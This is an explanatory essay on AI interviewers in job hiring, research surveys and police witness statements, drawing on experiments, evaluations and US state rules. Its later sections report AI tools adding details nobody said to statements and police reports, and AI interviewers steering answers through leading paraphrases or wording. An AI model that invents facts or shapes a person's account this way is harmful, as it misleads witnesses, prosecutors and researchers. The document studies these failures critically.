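Jabarian and Henkel had transcripts for 34,109 applications. Half of the AI's interviews covered at least ten topics, compared with a quarter of the recruiters'. Applicants also had more exchanges with the AI, asked it fewer questions and used fewer acknowledgements such as "uh-huh". In the human-led interviews, applicants who talked this way were more likely to get offers. Jabarian told Chicago Booth that the AI draws out information that predicts a real match with the job.

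The AI may have covered more topics, and perhaps produced more offers, partly because it let more applicants finish. Recruiters ended about 25 percent of their interviews early because the applicant failed a requirement, such as living close enough, while the AI did so in 7 percent.

The recruiters may also have marked the AI's interviews more generously. Where they recorded scores consistently, they gave applicants an average of 2.01 out of 3 after an AI interview and 1.90 after one they had conducted themselves. Recruiters may judge a recording differently because they did not have to keep the conversation going. The higher average could reflect better answers or easier marking, and the two cannot be separated in this design. Recruiters seemed somewhat cautious about the AI's interviews, giving the interview score less weight in their decisions and the English test more.

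Some AI interviews also failed in ways that human interviews don't. In 5 percent the applicant refused to continue with an AI, and in 7 percent the system broke down. The AI reached applicants sooner, but recruiters took longer to review its interviews. Among people hired remotely, the median time from application to first day was 22 days with the AI and 19 with a human, though that difference could be due to chance.

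When applicants could choose their interviewer, 78 percent of those who made a choice picked the AI. They may have had reasons other than thinking it was the better interviewer. The AI was available at any hour, including immediately, and it called remote applicants who did not respond to the offer of a choice to explain the options. Those who chose the AI had slightly lower test scores on average, with 3.14 out of 6 in English compared with 3.37 for those who chose a human.

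Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add in a revised version of *Voice AI in Firms* that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive. The experiment cannot show whether applicants described themselves more truthfully to the AI, because nobody checked their answers against their past. It also does not test software that makes the hiring decision, or interviews for jobs where a good answer is harder to recognise. Jabarian thinks current voice AI suits high-volume, structured roles best. He accepted an unpaid advisory post at PSG after the study ended, which the researchers disclosed. They had preregistered the experiment and say the company played no part in the analysis.

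### Presenting oneself to a machine

Applicants also change how they describe themselves when they think software will judge them. In 12 studies with 13,342 participants, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025, *AI assessment changes human behavior*) found that people presented themselves as more analytical and less intuitive to an AI than to a human, apparently because they believed AI values analysis most. In one study, 513 people imagined applying to a college. Those expecting an AI assessor rated their approach to a task as more analytical than those expecting a human did (6.00 vs. 5.59 out of 7) and less intuitive (4.20 vs. 4.82).

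Another study included people who described themselves without expecting to be assessed, which gives a rough idea of how they normally see themselves. Among the 1,138 participants who completed both stages, the average first-stage self-rating for being analytical was 5.42 with no assessor, 5.60 with a human and 5.85 with an AI. So people adjusted their self-descriptions for a human assessor too, but more for an AI.

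The researchers found that if an employer had accepted only people who scored above 6, 27 percent of participants would have qualified under AI assessment but not under human assessment. Other cut-offs gave similar results. The 27 percent figure probably overstates the AI's effect, since some people near the cut-off would have given a different answer on another day whoever assessed them.

People have little at stake in a survey, so Goergen and colleagues also gave them a reason to take the task seriously. To gain entry to a paid research pool, 1,789 people ranked eight of their own attributes, four analytical and four intuitive. The ranks of the four analytical attributes add up to 18 if a person favours neither kind, and to less if the analytical ones come higher. The median total was 18 for people who expected a human assessor and 16 for those who expected an algorithm.

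Many employers tell applicants that AI does the first assessment but a human decides. In a later study of about 2,300 people, this arrangement reduced the shift but did not remove it. The median was 18 with an AI alone, 19 with an AI followed by a human and 20 with a human alone.

None of these studies used a spoken interview, and the shifts were mostly small. In the Philippine experiment, the AI asked the questions but did not assess the applicants, so they may have had less reason to adjust their answers. An employer whose system scores the answers should expect some adjustment. It will cause the most trouble in jobs that depend on empathy or intuition, where applicants may hide the qualities the employer needs.

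### Scripts, coaching and applicants' reactions

An applicant can have a language model write answers in advance, or listen to the interview and suggest answers live. Jabarian and Henkel say an interviewer has to be secure against applicants who parrot buzzwords or read from a script, but none of their transcript measures would identify a scripted answer. Rich vocabulary and complex sentences both predicted offers in human-led interviews, and a language model can easily supply them. Asking for specifics helps against a memorised answer but much less against a live assistant. A supervised work sample, such as handling a practice call, is better evidence because the applicant has to do the work.

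Job applicants now often encounter AI. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), an online experiment on AI hiring in general, 74.9 percent of participants said an AI had evaluated them before. Participants were more inclined to withdraw their application when they thought the employer had less right to make decisions in a given way. Even people with no job at stake seem to associate AI interviewers with hiring. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, several of the 15 participants in a research interview about AI tools brought up job interviews unprompted. Applicants may therefore arrive with firm ideas about how the software will judge their answers.

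The applicants in the Philippines accepted offers at similar rates after AI and human interviews. In a survey, they rated the two as equally fair but the AI as less natural. About 3 percent reported gender discrimination after an AI interview, compared with 6 percent after a human one. This result is encouraging but tentative, because only 14 percent of those who received the survey completed it, and only 22 people in the human group reported discrimination.

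### The same questions for everyone

The lower rate of reported discrimination fits the main argument for standardised interviews. If every applicant gets the same questions, an interviewer cannot ask women about childcare and men about leadership. Jabarian and Henkel cite a 1994 meta-analysis which found that structured interviews detect talent better than unstructured ones.

The same question can be harder for some people to answer. In 2025 the ACLU filed a complaint for D.K., a deaf woman who had worked for the software company Intuit for several years and had applied for a promotion (ACLU, 2025). Intuit used an automated video interview from the company HireVue, which played its questions as audio. According to Public Justice's *D.K. v. Intuit/Hirevue*, many of the questions lacked the subtitles she had been led to expect. She did not get the promotion, and the feedback advised her to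 "practice active listening". These are allegations, but they show how a consistent interview could put one applicant at a disadvantage that a human interviewer would probably have noticed.

Adaptive follow-ups can repair some of this. An applicant who answers "I dealt with complaints" may have excellent experience but not realise how much detail the employer expects. "Tell me about one of them" gives her a second chance to provide the detail that a more polished applicant would have volunteered. But the system might give these chances unevenly. It might ask more about a well-known employer than an obscure one, or ask fewer follow-ups of someone whose accent it transcribes badly.

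A reasonable compromise is to fix the main questions and the conditions for a follow-up. If an answer does not say what the applicant did or how it turned out, the system asks for the missing detail up to twice, using the same wording for every applicant. This is close to what Jabarian and Henkel call "controlled variance", in which interviews are consistent but still respond to the individual.

### American rules in December 2026

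American law on AI interviews varies by state and city.

| Rule | Status | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act | In force since 2020 | Explain any AI analysis of a video interview and get the applicant's consent beforehand |
| Illinois HB 3773 | In force since January 2026 | Tell applicants about AI use in hiring, and do not use AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect |
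| New York City Local Law 144 | In force | Commission a yearly bias audit, publish a summary and notify applicants in advance |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Give notice, explain adverse decisions, correct wrong data and offer human review |
| California civil rights regulations | In force since October 2025 | Apply discrimination law to automated hiring tools and keep records |
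| California privacy regulations on automated decisions | Take effect 1 January 2027 | Give notice, access and, with exceptions, a way to opt out |

These rules mostly concern analysing, scoring and deciding. New York's rule applies when a tool produces a score, classification or recommendation that substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and California's privacy rules apply when software wholly or largely replaces human judgement. An AI interviewer that only asks questions and passes the recording to a recruiter, as in the Philippines, may fall outside both, although its questions influence what the recruiter hears. New York's audit also compares results by sex, race and ethnicity but not disability, so it would not reveal a problem like the one D.K. alleges.

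Colorado's law is the least settled. It replaces a 2024 act that the state never implemented (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Employers will have 30 days after an adverse decision to plainly explain it and the software's role, according to a Taiwanese news report (葉, 2026, *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*). The state's attorney general enforces the law, and applicants cannot sue under it. The law covers software that "materially influences" a decision, and the attorney general has been consulting on how much influence counts as material.

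The rules were still in draft in late October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complained on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the attorney general's plan to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" would not bind later decisions. LawFuel reported in June that a court had paused enforcement during a lawsuit by the AI company xAI. The pause will last until two weeks after a ruling on a motion that xAI will file only once the rules are final. Enforcement will therefore probably begin some time after the law takes effect.

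Lawsuits over AI interviews have so far resolved few legal questions. Three applicants claimed that HireVue collected their facial and voice data without the consent that Illinois's biometric privacy law requires. They dropped the case in January 2026, two months after a judge allowed it to proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Job Seekers Drop HireVue Lawsuit Over Biometric Data Collection* (2026). That law covers voiceprints, which identify a person by voice. An ordinary audio recording is not a voiceprint, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. In 2024, the pharmacy chain CVS privately settled a Massachusetts applicant's claim that its video interview amounted to an illegal lie-detector test. Larger cases against Workday and Eightfold concern application-screening software, not interviews. A hearing on whether the Workday case can proceed as a class action is due in March 2027,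 according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

### What to disclose, offer and check

Before the interview, an employer should tell applicants that software will ask the questions, whether it will also score the answers, and who will make the hiring decision. The employer should also say which qualities it is assessing. Otherwise applicants will guess, and research by Goergen and colleagues suggests that many will assume AI values analytical traits. Participants who were asked to consider why this assumption might be wrong described themselves to the AI much as they did to a human. Those who were told outright that it was a misjudgement, and asked to explain why AI might value intuition, presented themselves as less analytical than people facing a human assessor. Vague reassurance about how sensitive the software is could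 therefore replace one distortion with another. A short, accurate list of criteria is better, even though it lets applicants tailor their answers, because those with a coach would do so anyway.

Applicants should be able to choose a human interviewer without giving a reason or waiting much longer, and a deaf applicant should be able to get accurate captions or another format. But the choice can count against applicants. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model by Jabarian and Reshidi, based on the Philippine data, in which an employer treats an applicant's choice of interviewer as a clue to ability. In the model, this helps stronger applicants and leaves weaker ones worse off than if interviewers were assigned at random. If the employer ignores the choice, applicants gain but the employer hires more poor matches. An employer that offers a human interviewer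 as an accommodation should accept the additional poor matches and hide the choice from whoever scores the interview. The simplest way is to have someone check the transcripts against the audio, then give recruiters versions to score that label every interviewer the same.

The employer should regularly listen to a sample of interviews, including some from people it rejected and some that ended early. It should check whether the AI interviewer praises particular answers, and count how many follow-ups different groups of applicants receive. It should also compare how often each group finishes the interview, because applicants who hang up get no score and may not appear in an audit of scores. Before rejecting someone over a particular answer, a recruiter should listen to the recording of it. The recruiter should also check any claim that decides a hire with a reference or a work sample.

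## Interviewing people for research

Researchers usually care less about any one answer than about the pattern across all of them, so the main danger is an interviewer that pushes many answers in the same direction.

Survey researchers want everyone to get the same question. Under the usual rules, an interviewer reads each question as written, records the answer as given and follows up inadequate answers without hinting at better ones. Qualitative researchers want to know how people think, so they let the interviewer probe. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (Wuttke, Lang and colleagues, 2026) describes three hypothetical people who give the same anti-immigration answer on a survey scale. The first has struggled to find a flat. The second likes his immigrant colleagues but distinguishes "sustainable" from "excessive" immigration, and the third is repeating what her family thinks. A survey would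 treat their answers as identical. Skilled human interviewers can tell them apart, but they are expensive, so studies of this kind have usually been small. AI interviewers could make them much larger.

### Interviewer effects

Answers can vary with who asks the questions and how, which survey researchers call interviewer effects. *The influence of interviewers on survey responses among female sex workers* (Harling, Chanda and colleagues, 2019) analyses a survey in Zambia in which 16 interviewers questioned 965 women. The women were assigned to interviewers by chance, so those interviewed by women and those interviewed by men should have had similar experiences. But among women who reported physical abuse in the past year, an estimated 79 percent of those interviewed by a woman said a client had abused them, compared with 37 percent of those interviewed by a man.

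Olson, Smyth and colleagues (2020), in *The Past, Present, and Future of Research on Interviewer Effects*, distinguish two kinds of error. If interviewers push answers in different directions, the average becomes less precise, which is variance. If they push in the same direction, the average is wrong, which is bias. Interviewers multiply the variance of an average by

1 + (b − 1) × IIC

where b is the number of interviews per interviewer and IIC, the intra-interviewer correlation, measures how much answers to the same interviewer resemble each other. The IIC is typically below 0.02. At 0.02, with 50 interviews each, the multiplier is 1.98, which makes the margin of error about 40 percent wider. Sensitive and open-ended questions tend to have larger effects, according to *Interviewer effects on abortion reporting*. For most topics in the Zambian survey, interviewers accounted for over 15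 percent of the variance.

### One interviewer for ten thousand people

Suppose half of a population supports a policy, and 200 human interviewers question 50 people each. With an IIC of 0.02, a typical interviewer shifts support by about 7 percentage points (√(0.02 × 0.25) ≈ 0.07), some upwards and some downwards. If these shifts average out, the survey should come within about 1.4 points of the truth. If one AI interviewer instead questioned all 10,000 people, and its wording raised support by the same 7 points, the survey's estimate would be about 7 points too high.

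| Interviews | Human team | One AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50% ± 1.4 | 57% ± 1.0 |
| 40,000 (800 human interviewers) | 50% ± 0.7 | 57% ± 0.5 |

The AI survey looks more precise but is wrong by 7 points, and quadrupling the sample would make it look more precise still without reducing that error. When one interviewer conducts all 10,000 interviews (b = 10,000), the formula multiplies the variance by about 201, so the interviews contain about as much information as 50 independent ones. The researcher cannot discover this from the data, because estimating the intra-interviewer correlation (IIC) requires comparing interviewers and there is only one.

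A real AI interviewer might influence answers less than a typical human does. If its wording varies between interviews, some of its errors will average out. Human teams can share a bias too, and an all-male team in Zambia probably would have shared one. When a researcher compares, say, younger and older people, a bias cancels out as long as it affects both groups equally.

Austin, Hohe and colleagues (2025) show in *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys* that an AI interview can shift people's answers. They asked 2,243 Americans about tariffs and about letting undocumented immigrants stay, and randomly varied whether and when an AI interviewed them. People who talked to the AI before answering a survey question on immigration were 0.35 points more supportive on a seven-point scale. Answers about tariffs did not shift this way, so a researcher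 could not correct for the effect by subtracting a fixed amount.

Other participants answered the survey question, explained their answer to the AI and later answered the question again. Their views became slightly more extreme, by 0.064 points on immigration and 0.045 on tariffs. Ohio State University's *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions* (2025) attributes this to the AI conversation. But people who only got a written "why" question moved almost as far on immigration (0.057), although that shift could be due to chance. Having to explain an answer may be enough to make people's views more extreme.

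### Topic guide, follow-ups and stopping rule

An AI-led interview starts from a topic guide, which lists the subjects and main questions. The researcher also needs rules for when to follow up and when to stop. *AInterviewer* (Gårdhus, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source platform that keeps these parts separate. The software can ask the main questions word for word. One language-model component writes follow-ups, another rewords a main question to reflect earlier answers, and a third makes yes/no decisions, such as whether the participant has already answered a question, refused to answer it or had enough follow-ups.

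Other systems leave more to the model. The economists Friedrich Geiecke and Xavier Jaravel built a platform that can run thousands of interviews within hours. In an example LSE published, the prompt tells the model that it is a professor specialising in qualitative methods and should find out what gives a person's life meaning.

In *Conducting Qualitative Interviews with AI*, Chopra and Haaland (2023) used an AI interviewer to ask 381 people why they did not own stocks. Many answers suggested that people thought of investing as an active pursuit. The researchers then ran a separate large survey and found that stock owners and non-owners thought about investing differently. This is a sensible use of the method because the survey could have contradicted what the interviews suggested.

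The largest example is Anthropic Interviewer, a version of Anthropic's language model Claude that the company uses for research. According to Anthropic, Claude drafts the topic guide, conducts the interviews and helps analyse them, while researchers revise the guide and check the findings. The company first tried it on 1,250 professionals. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries gave interviews in 70 languages during one week of December 2025. For comparison, The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* puts the USC Shoah Foundation's archive at 52,000 to 59,000 genocide testimonies.

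Claude sorted each person's main wish into a category. The most common were doing better work (18.8 percent), personal growth or wellbeing (13.7 percent) and help with managing life (13.5 percent). When asked whether AI had ever taken a step towards their wish, 81 percent of people said yes. The most common worry was unreliability (26.7 percent).

Sorting interviews one at a time, as Claude did, is safer than asking a model for an overall impression. Austin and colleagues asked a model to summarise people's reasons for supporting legal status for immigrants and rate how common each was. It rated concern about criminal records "medium" and concern about families "high". Labelling the answers individually showed that 48.6 percent had mentioned criminal records and 13.5 percent had mentioned families.

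### Comparisons with human interviewers

In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) tested AInterviewer against two human interviewers who had some training but were not experts. They randomly assigned university students to a text-chat interview about times they had needed help with their studies, and analysed 41 interviews. The AI interviewer ran on a small model hosted on the researchers' own computers.

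| Average per interview | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 31 | 14 |
| Characters written by the student | 3,244 | 1,968 |
| Characters per answer | 112 | 150 |
| Specificity (1 to 5) | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Relevance (1 to 5) | 4.9 | 4.9 |

Students wrote 65 percent more for the AI because it asked more questions. It took about 3 seconds to write each one, while the human interviewers took 39. A spoken interview would remove much of that advantage. The differences in specificity and in length per answer could be due to chance, but the study was too small to show that the two kinds of interviewer were equally good. On specificity, the data are compatible with anything from a human advantage of 0.71 points to an AI advantage of 0.36.

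Five of the 20 students in the AI group skipped a total of 22 questions, while nobody in the human group skipped any. These students may have found it easier to refuse a machine, or they may have tired of its follow-ups, since seven of the AI interviews reached the maximum of 44 questions. The results describe the system only after repairs, because the researchers discarded all four AI interviews from the first day, when the system repeated questions and once produced long irrelevant passages.

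Geiecke and Jaravel asked sociology PhD students to rate transcripts of their AI's interviews. The raters judged the interviews about as good as an average human expert's, according to Digital Scholarship's *AI Can Carry out Qualitative Research at Unprecedented Scale*. But they were comparing the transcripts with what they imagined an expert would achieve in a text chat, not with real expert interviews. Wuttke and colleagues cite another study in which AI interviews produced less rich data than interviews by experts.

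*Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (Tirumala, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the evidence on AI voice interviewers and concluded that they already outperform the older telephone systems that ask people to press a key. But voice adds other problems. The best English speech recognition gets about 5 percent of words wrong, and the average error rate rises to about 10.9 percent when it has to work in real time. Software can check a multiple-choice answer against the list of options, but it can't check an open answer this way. The systems reviewed also lost the speaker's tone when they converted speech to text. Newer models that process speech directly may do better.

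Three of the review's four authors work at VKL Research, and one of them, Danny Leybzon, also led one of the main studies it relies on, *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025). In that study, an AI interviewer conducted a real 123-question telephone survey. Of the people who finished it, 86 percent called the experience neutral or positive, but this figure excludes everyone who hung up.

*When the Interviewer Is a Bot* classified each of a voice interviewer's 428 turns. Only 4.9 percent were follow-ups asking for an example or more detail, while 27.1 percent were bare acknowledgements. The bot kept asking multi-part questions, and when it asked two at once, participants often answered only the first. It also interrupted people, left long silences and once ended an interview while the participant was still engaged.

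Five of the 15 participants felt more comfortable or more willing to share because nobody was watching or judging them. But some put less effort into their answers, and one "didn't feel the need to delve deeper". Studies of AI interviewers should therefore measure willingness to disclose separately from the depth of answers. Trust depended more on the setting than on how well the bot conversed. Participants accepted the bot for standardised tasks, but where they expected care, some took its use as a sign that the organisation could not be bothered to send a person.

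### How a follow-up can strengthen an answer

The same participants found repeated phrases such as "wow, that's interesting" hollow, but felt that the bot was listening when it paraphrased their answers. A paraphrase can also change an answer, however. One participant said that AI would alter people's responsibilities at work, and that this might not benefit companies or the job market. The bot replied, "And you're right, that could affect how many roles are needed", and went on to its next question. The participant had not mentioned the number of roles, and had no natural opening to point this out.

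An inaccurate paraphrase does more harm when the interviewer's next question builds on it. Suppose a participant in a migration study says, "Rents have gone up a lot, and more people are moving here." The interviewer replies, "So immigration has pushed up your rent. How has that affected you?" She describes moving to a smaller flat. She never said that immigration had raised her rent, or even that the people moving in were immigrants, but by answering she seems to accept both. Software that sorts the transcripts will probably count her among those who blame immigration for housing costs. The interviewer could have let her give her own explanation by saying, "You said rents have gone up a lot. Tell me more about that."

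Interviewers can shape people's answers without saying anything false. Anthropic's interviewer asked people what achieving their wish would make possible. In response, some who had wanted AI to automate their emails said they wanted more time with their families, which Anthropic presents as their underlying wish. That may be right, but the question assumes there is a deeper wish, and family is an easy and respectable answer. Because Anthropic put each person in a single main category, one follow-up could change someone's category. Leaving the question out for a random half of participants would show how much it changed the results.

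### Adaptive or fixed follow-ups

Adaptive follow-ups, which the model writes in response to an answer, have to be useful enough to justify this risk. In the experiment by Austin and colleagues, people questioned by the AI wrote more than twice as much as people who got one generic written "why" question, and gave 0.75 more reasons on immigration and 0.63 more on tariffs. But the AI could ask three follow-ups, so some of the gain may have come from asking more questions rather than adapting them.

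*What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* compared adaptive follow-up questions with fixed ones. Twenty-six people answered ten core questions, three to five adaptive follow-ups and four fixed ones. They also made decisions in 25 dilemmas, and another model predicted those decisions from the interviews. It scored 40.2 percent with the adaptive follow-ups and 39.4 percent with the fixed ones, a difference well within chance. Across all 46 people in the study, predicting the most common answer scored 40.7 percent, slightly better than using the full interviews.

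This comparison does not show which kind of follow-up is better for other purposes. If neither the core questions nor the follow-ups revealed how people would decide, adaptive questions had little to improve. The same transcripts did help the model guess people's personality types. A researcher who can write four good follow-ups in advance should not assume that a model's improvised ones will be better.

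A human can also screen the model's suggestions. In *Ethics and Social Responsibility in AI-Assisted Interviewing* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 17 people with experience of qualitative research each interviewed a researcher playing a participant. A second researcher asked the "participant" some follow-up questions written by GPT-4o. The interviewers judged these questions before and after learning where they came from. They worried about offensive wording, divided attention, unfairness to people less used to technology, privacy, and who would be responsible for a harmful question. A minority thought that a model following language guidelines might make fewer mistakes than a person. The interviewers' worries were about future use, not harms they had seen, and ten of the 17 were novices. Zhang and colleagues recommend that the interviewer be able to approve, hold or skip each suggestion.

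### Sensitive topics and consent

People sometimes tell a machine things they would hide from a person, which is a reason to use one for questions about violence or drug use. But *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) advises researchers not to rely on AI interviews alone for sensitive topics. Ordinary topics can also become sensitive. When Anthropic asked people about their hopes for AI, some described bereavement and living under shelling in Ukraine. Every study therefore needs a rule for what the software does when a participant is in distress, and a person the participant can contact.

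Before people agreed to take part, Anthropic told them that it would use their answers for research and might publish them with identifying information removed. Participants should also know that the interviewer is software, which company's servers will process their answers, whether anyone may use those answers to train or improve a product, and how to skip a question or withdraw. Removing names may not be enough to keep participants anonymous. Guven and colleagues withheld their students' background details because a combination such as age, gender, region and degree course could identify almost anyone in such a small group. They also kept the interviews on their own computers, which avoids sending confidential material to an AI company.

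### When a company's model asks about its own products

For its study, Anthropic, which sells Claude, used Claude to interview Claude users about AI, sort their answers and pick out quotations for the report. Participants may be reluctant to criticise Claude when it is interviewing them. One South Korean participant, describing a strained friendship, said "I talked more with you [Claude] then", so at least that person treated the interviewer and the product as the same.

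The sample also favours people who like AI enough to have an account, so the finding that AI had helped 81 percent of them cannot be applied to the general public. Anthropic removed the names of other companies' products from the answers, which makes it harder to tell whose product people were praising or criticising. Claude's sorting may also introduce bias, since language models tend to favour text written by models in their own family. For this reason, the study that compared adaptive and fixed follow-ups used a model from a different company to check its predictions.

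None of this shows that Anthropic distorted the results. It published plenty of criticism, including the South Korean participant's regret at turning to Claude and losing the friend. It also reported, from a later survey not limited to Claude users, that only 15 percent of Americans trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used. But outsiders would have more reason to trust the interview results if an independent team had chosen the questions, used another company's model for some of the interviews and sorted a sample of the answers by hand.

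Social Science Space (2026) criticises Anthropic Interviewer for lacking positionality, the qualitative researcher's practice of considering how their identity and experience affect the research. Software has no life history to reflect on, but the people who wrote its instructions can reflect on theirs and disclose their interests and assumptions.

### Choices for a researcher

The main questions should have fixed wording. Any survey question that the researcher wants to compare with an ordinary survey should come before the conversation. The researcher can also fix the first follow-up to each question and let the model write only the later ones.

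Researchers can measure the effect of wording by randomly assigning participants different versions of a question. If 10,000 people each get one of four versions and support ranges from 48 to 57 percent between versions, the wording shifts the result by far more than the margin of error. But all four versions can share a bias, especially if the same model wrote them. Randomly assigning a few hundred participants to a human interviewer, and others to a different model, would reveal some biases that varying the wording would not.

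Participants should be able to review what the system concluded about them, because summaries may omit or alter details. Asking "Is this right?" invites them to agree, as they may have done with a paraphrase during the interview. Showing them the summary beside their own words and asking what they would change is better. The researcher should keep both the original and revised summaries, since some people will have changed their minds.

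Finally, the researcher should publish the topic guide, the full prompts, the settings and the exact model version. When Wuttke and colleagues tried switching from GPT-4o to GPT-5, their interviewer lost focus and asked too many follow-ups, so they went back to GPT-4o. The study of one-hour interviews used different models for its two groups of participants because the developer had withdrawn the first model. A researcher who hosts an open model can keep the same version for the whole study and share it with anyone who wants to repeat the work.

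## Turning an interview into a written statement

The prosecutor who decides whether to charge someone over the pub fight will probably read the witnesses' statements instead of listening to their interviews. When software prepares a statement, it transcribes the interview, condenses what seems relevant, and rewrites it as a formal first-person account. The witness then reads and signs it. Her meaning can change at every step, even if the interviewer asked only good questions.

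### How a guess becomes a fact

Suppose she is describing the man who was shouting.

| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| Speech | "He was shouting and I think he had, um, something, maybe, in his hand." |
| Transcript | "He was shouting and I think he had something in his hand." |
| Summary | Man shouting, something in his hand. |
| Draft statement | "The man was shouting and holding an object in his hand." |

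The transcript omits "maybe" along with "um". The summary leaves out "I think" to save space, and the draft statement changes "something" to "an object". Each change is small, but a prosecutor who reads only the draft will wonder whether the man was armed.

The witness should catch this when she reads the draft, but she may sign without believing the sentence because the draft looks official and is close to what she said. Or she may read "holding an object", picture it, and later mistake that picture for something she saw (a source-monitoring error). The draft is likely to persuade her because it is written in her own voice and almost everything else in it is true. If she rereads it before the trial, she sees the false detail again.

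The closest experiment, *Memory Blindness* (2016), did not involve AI. Cochran, Greenspan, Bogart and Loftus showed people slides of a crime, collected their reports and later gave them altered versions. Most people did not notice the changes, and their memories shifted towards the altered versions. The changes were deliberate, so the study cannot show how often a drafting tool would make changes that witnesses miss.

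### Errors in the transcript

Speech-recognition software makes more mistakes with some speakers than with others. In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested five commercial systems, which on average got 35 percent of words wrong for Black American speakers and 19 percent for white ones. Newer systems are much better, and the 2025 review by Tirumala and colleagues put the best at about 5 percent for English, but that overall figure does not show whether the gap between groups has closed. Error rates also count all words equally, so losing the "not" from "I did not see a bottle" counts as one error in six words even though it reverses the meaning.

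The software can also add text that nobody said. In 2024 Koenecke and others reported that a 2023 version of Whisper, an OpenAI system, added made-up phrases or sentences to its transcripts of about 1 percent of the recordings they tested. Nearly 40 percent of these additions were potentially harmful, for example because they described violence. They were more common when the speaker left long pauses, as a distressed witness might.

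British police had the same problem in a trial of ADA, a tool that drafts witness statements from officers' video interviews with victims of domestic abuse. *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence to Witness Statement* (Walley and Glasspoole-Bird, 2025) covers the tool's first version at Hertfordshire Constabulary. The transcripts included words nobody had said, such as the name of an Indian politician, Akhilesh Yadav. The software also replaced swear words with asterisks, although a statement should give an offender's exact words. The developers fixed the early faults quickly, but the fixes caused new ones.

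Even correctly transcribed words can mislead if they come from the wrong source. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* describes a case in Utah in which a film was playing during an incident and the draft report said the officer had turned into a frog. A reader would notice that error, but might mistake dialogue from a crime film for the words of someone at the scene.

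### What the draft adds

ADA took two or three minutes to turn a finished interview into a draft statement. According to its error log, one draft described a man as having "a known history of violence", which the victim had never mentioned. Another included clear weather and "no obstructions to my view", though the witness had described neither, and the invented clear view would have made her look more reliable in court.

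Walley and Glasspoole-Bird also compared passages that ADA and an officer wrote from the same interview, disguised for publication. In the officer's version, a man pinned the victim down with his hands around her neck but "didn't squeeze". ADA wrote that he assaulted her "by attempting to strangle me", which attributes an intention to him and describes a specific offence. The officer wrote that he knocked the phone out of her hand, while ADA wrote that he took it and disconnected her emergency call. The evaluation doesn't establish which version of the phone incident was right, so the officer may have made the mistake.

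ADA's statements had fewer grammatical errors than the officers' statements but used longer words and were harder to read. One included the word "insidious", which the officer knew the witness had not said. A witness who doesn't talk the way her statement is written may seem unreliable in court.

The drafting tool can also affect the questions officers ask. ADA worked only from audio, so officers had to make sure someone mentioned visible injuries aloud. One officer gave the example of telling the victim that he could see a bruise, asking how it happened, and adding, "Is that from the offender?" The last question suggests an answer, and the remark and the first question would have been enough.

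American police more often use AI to draft officers' own reports. Hundreds of departments use Draft One, a tool from the body-camera maker Axon that writes a report from the camera's audio. *AI is writing police reports* (Fradella and White, 2026) describes an Australian test on a past case. A woman had said on camera that there were "no threats or anything like that", but the draft said someone had threatened her life. The Federation of American Scientists describes a Carnegie Mellon University project in which the notes on an assault said the victim had not gone to a medical facility but gave no reason. The AI-written report said the victim had refused to go.

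### Mistakes that survive review

Vendors rely on officers to correct these drafts. The Carnegie Mellon researchers tested how well officers do this by giving experienced officers prewritten reports that contained invented details, omissions and events in the wrong order. The officers missed many of the errors, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife. They were taking part in a university exercise and had no training in editing AI text, so trained officers working on real cases may do better.

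Prosecutors have found such errors in real reports. In September 2024 Daniel Clark, chief deputy prosecutor for King County, which includes Seattle, told police in a memo that his office would not accept narratives written with AI. According to Resch's *Generative Suspicion*, the memo cited a report in which Draft One had placed an officer at a scene where the officer had not been. Officers must declare under penalty of perjury that their reports are accurate, but Clark warned that some errors are "so small that they will be missed in review", as quoted in Rude Vulture's *Police increasingly using Generative AI to Write Police Reports Despite Great Dangers*. For years afterwards, defence lawyers could raise such a mistake whenever the officer testified.

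Supervisors may not catch the errors either. Adams et al. (2026) asked 92 sergeants and more senior officers to assess 80 reports from a randomised trial without telling them which ones involved AI. According to the ACLU of North Dakota, 20 of the reports were AI-assisted. The reviewers identified these no better than chance, and they approved about 22 percent of reports whether or not AI was used.

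The reviewers also rated the AI-assisted reports as less accurate, by enough to move a typical report from the 50th to the 36th percentile. That result is tentative because accuracy was one of six ratings, and its p-value of 0.038 would not be significant after a strict correction for six tests. All six ratings favoured the reports written without AI, but the same reviewers gave them all, so they are not independent evidence. The study also measured how accurate the reports seemed, not whether they matched the footage.

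Axon can insert absurd sentences into drafts to make officers read the drafts. Resch gives the example of a spy network of highly trained squirrels. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that this works well, because the planted errors are unlike the ones AI usually makes. An officer could delete the sentence about squirrels and still miss a more plausible error, such as one about a knife.

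An officer took part in every encounter these tools worked from, and might notice a sentence he did not remember hearing. When an AI interviewer also writes the statement, only the witness can notice such a sentence without going back to the recording.

### Whether drafting saves time

In *No Man's Hand*, Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 85 officers in Manchester, New Hampshire, to write reports as usual or with Draft One. Across 755 reports, those written with Draft One took 30 minutes less on average, but a few extremely long reports made this estimate very imprecise. The data were compatible with anything from 107 minutes saved to 48 minutes lost.

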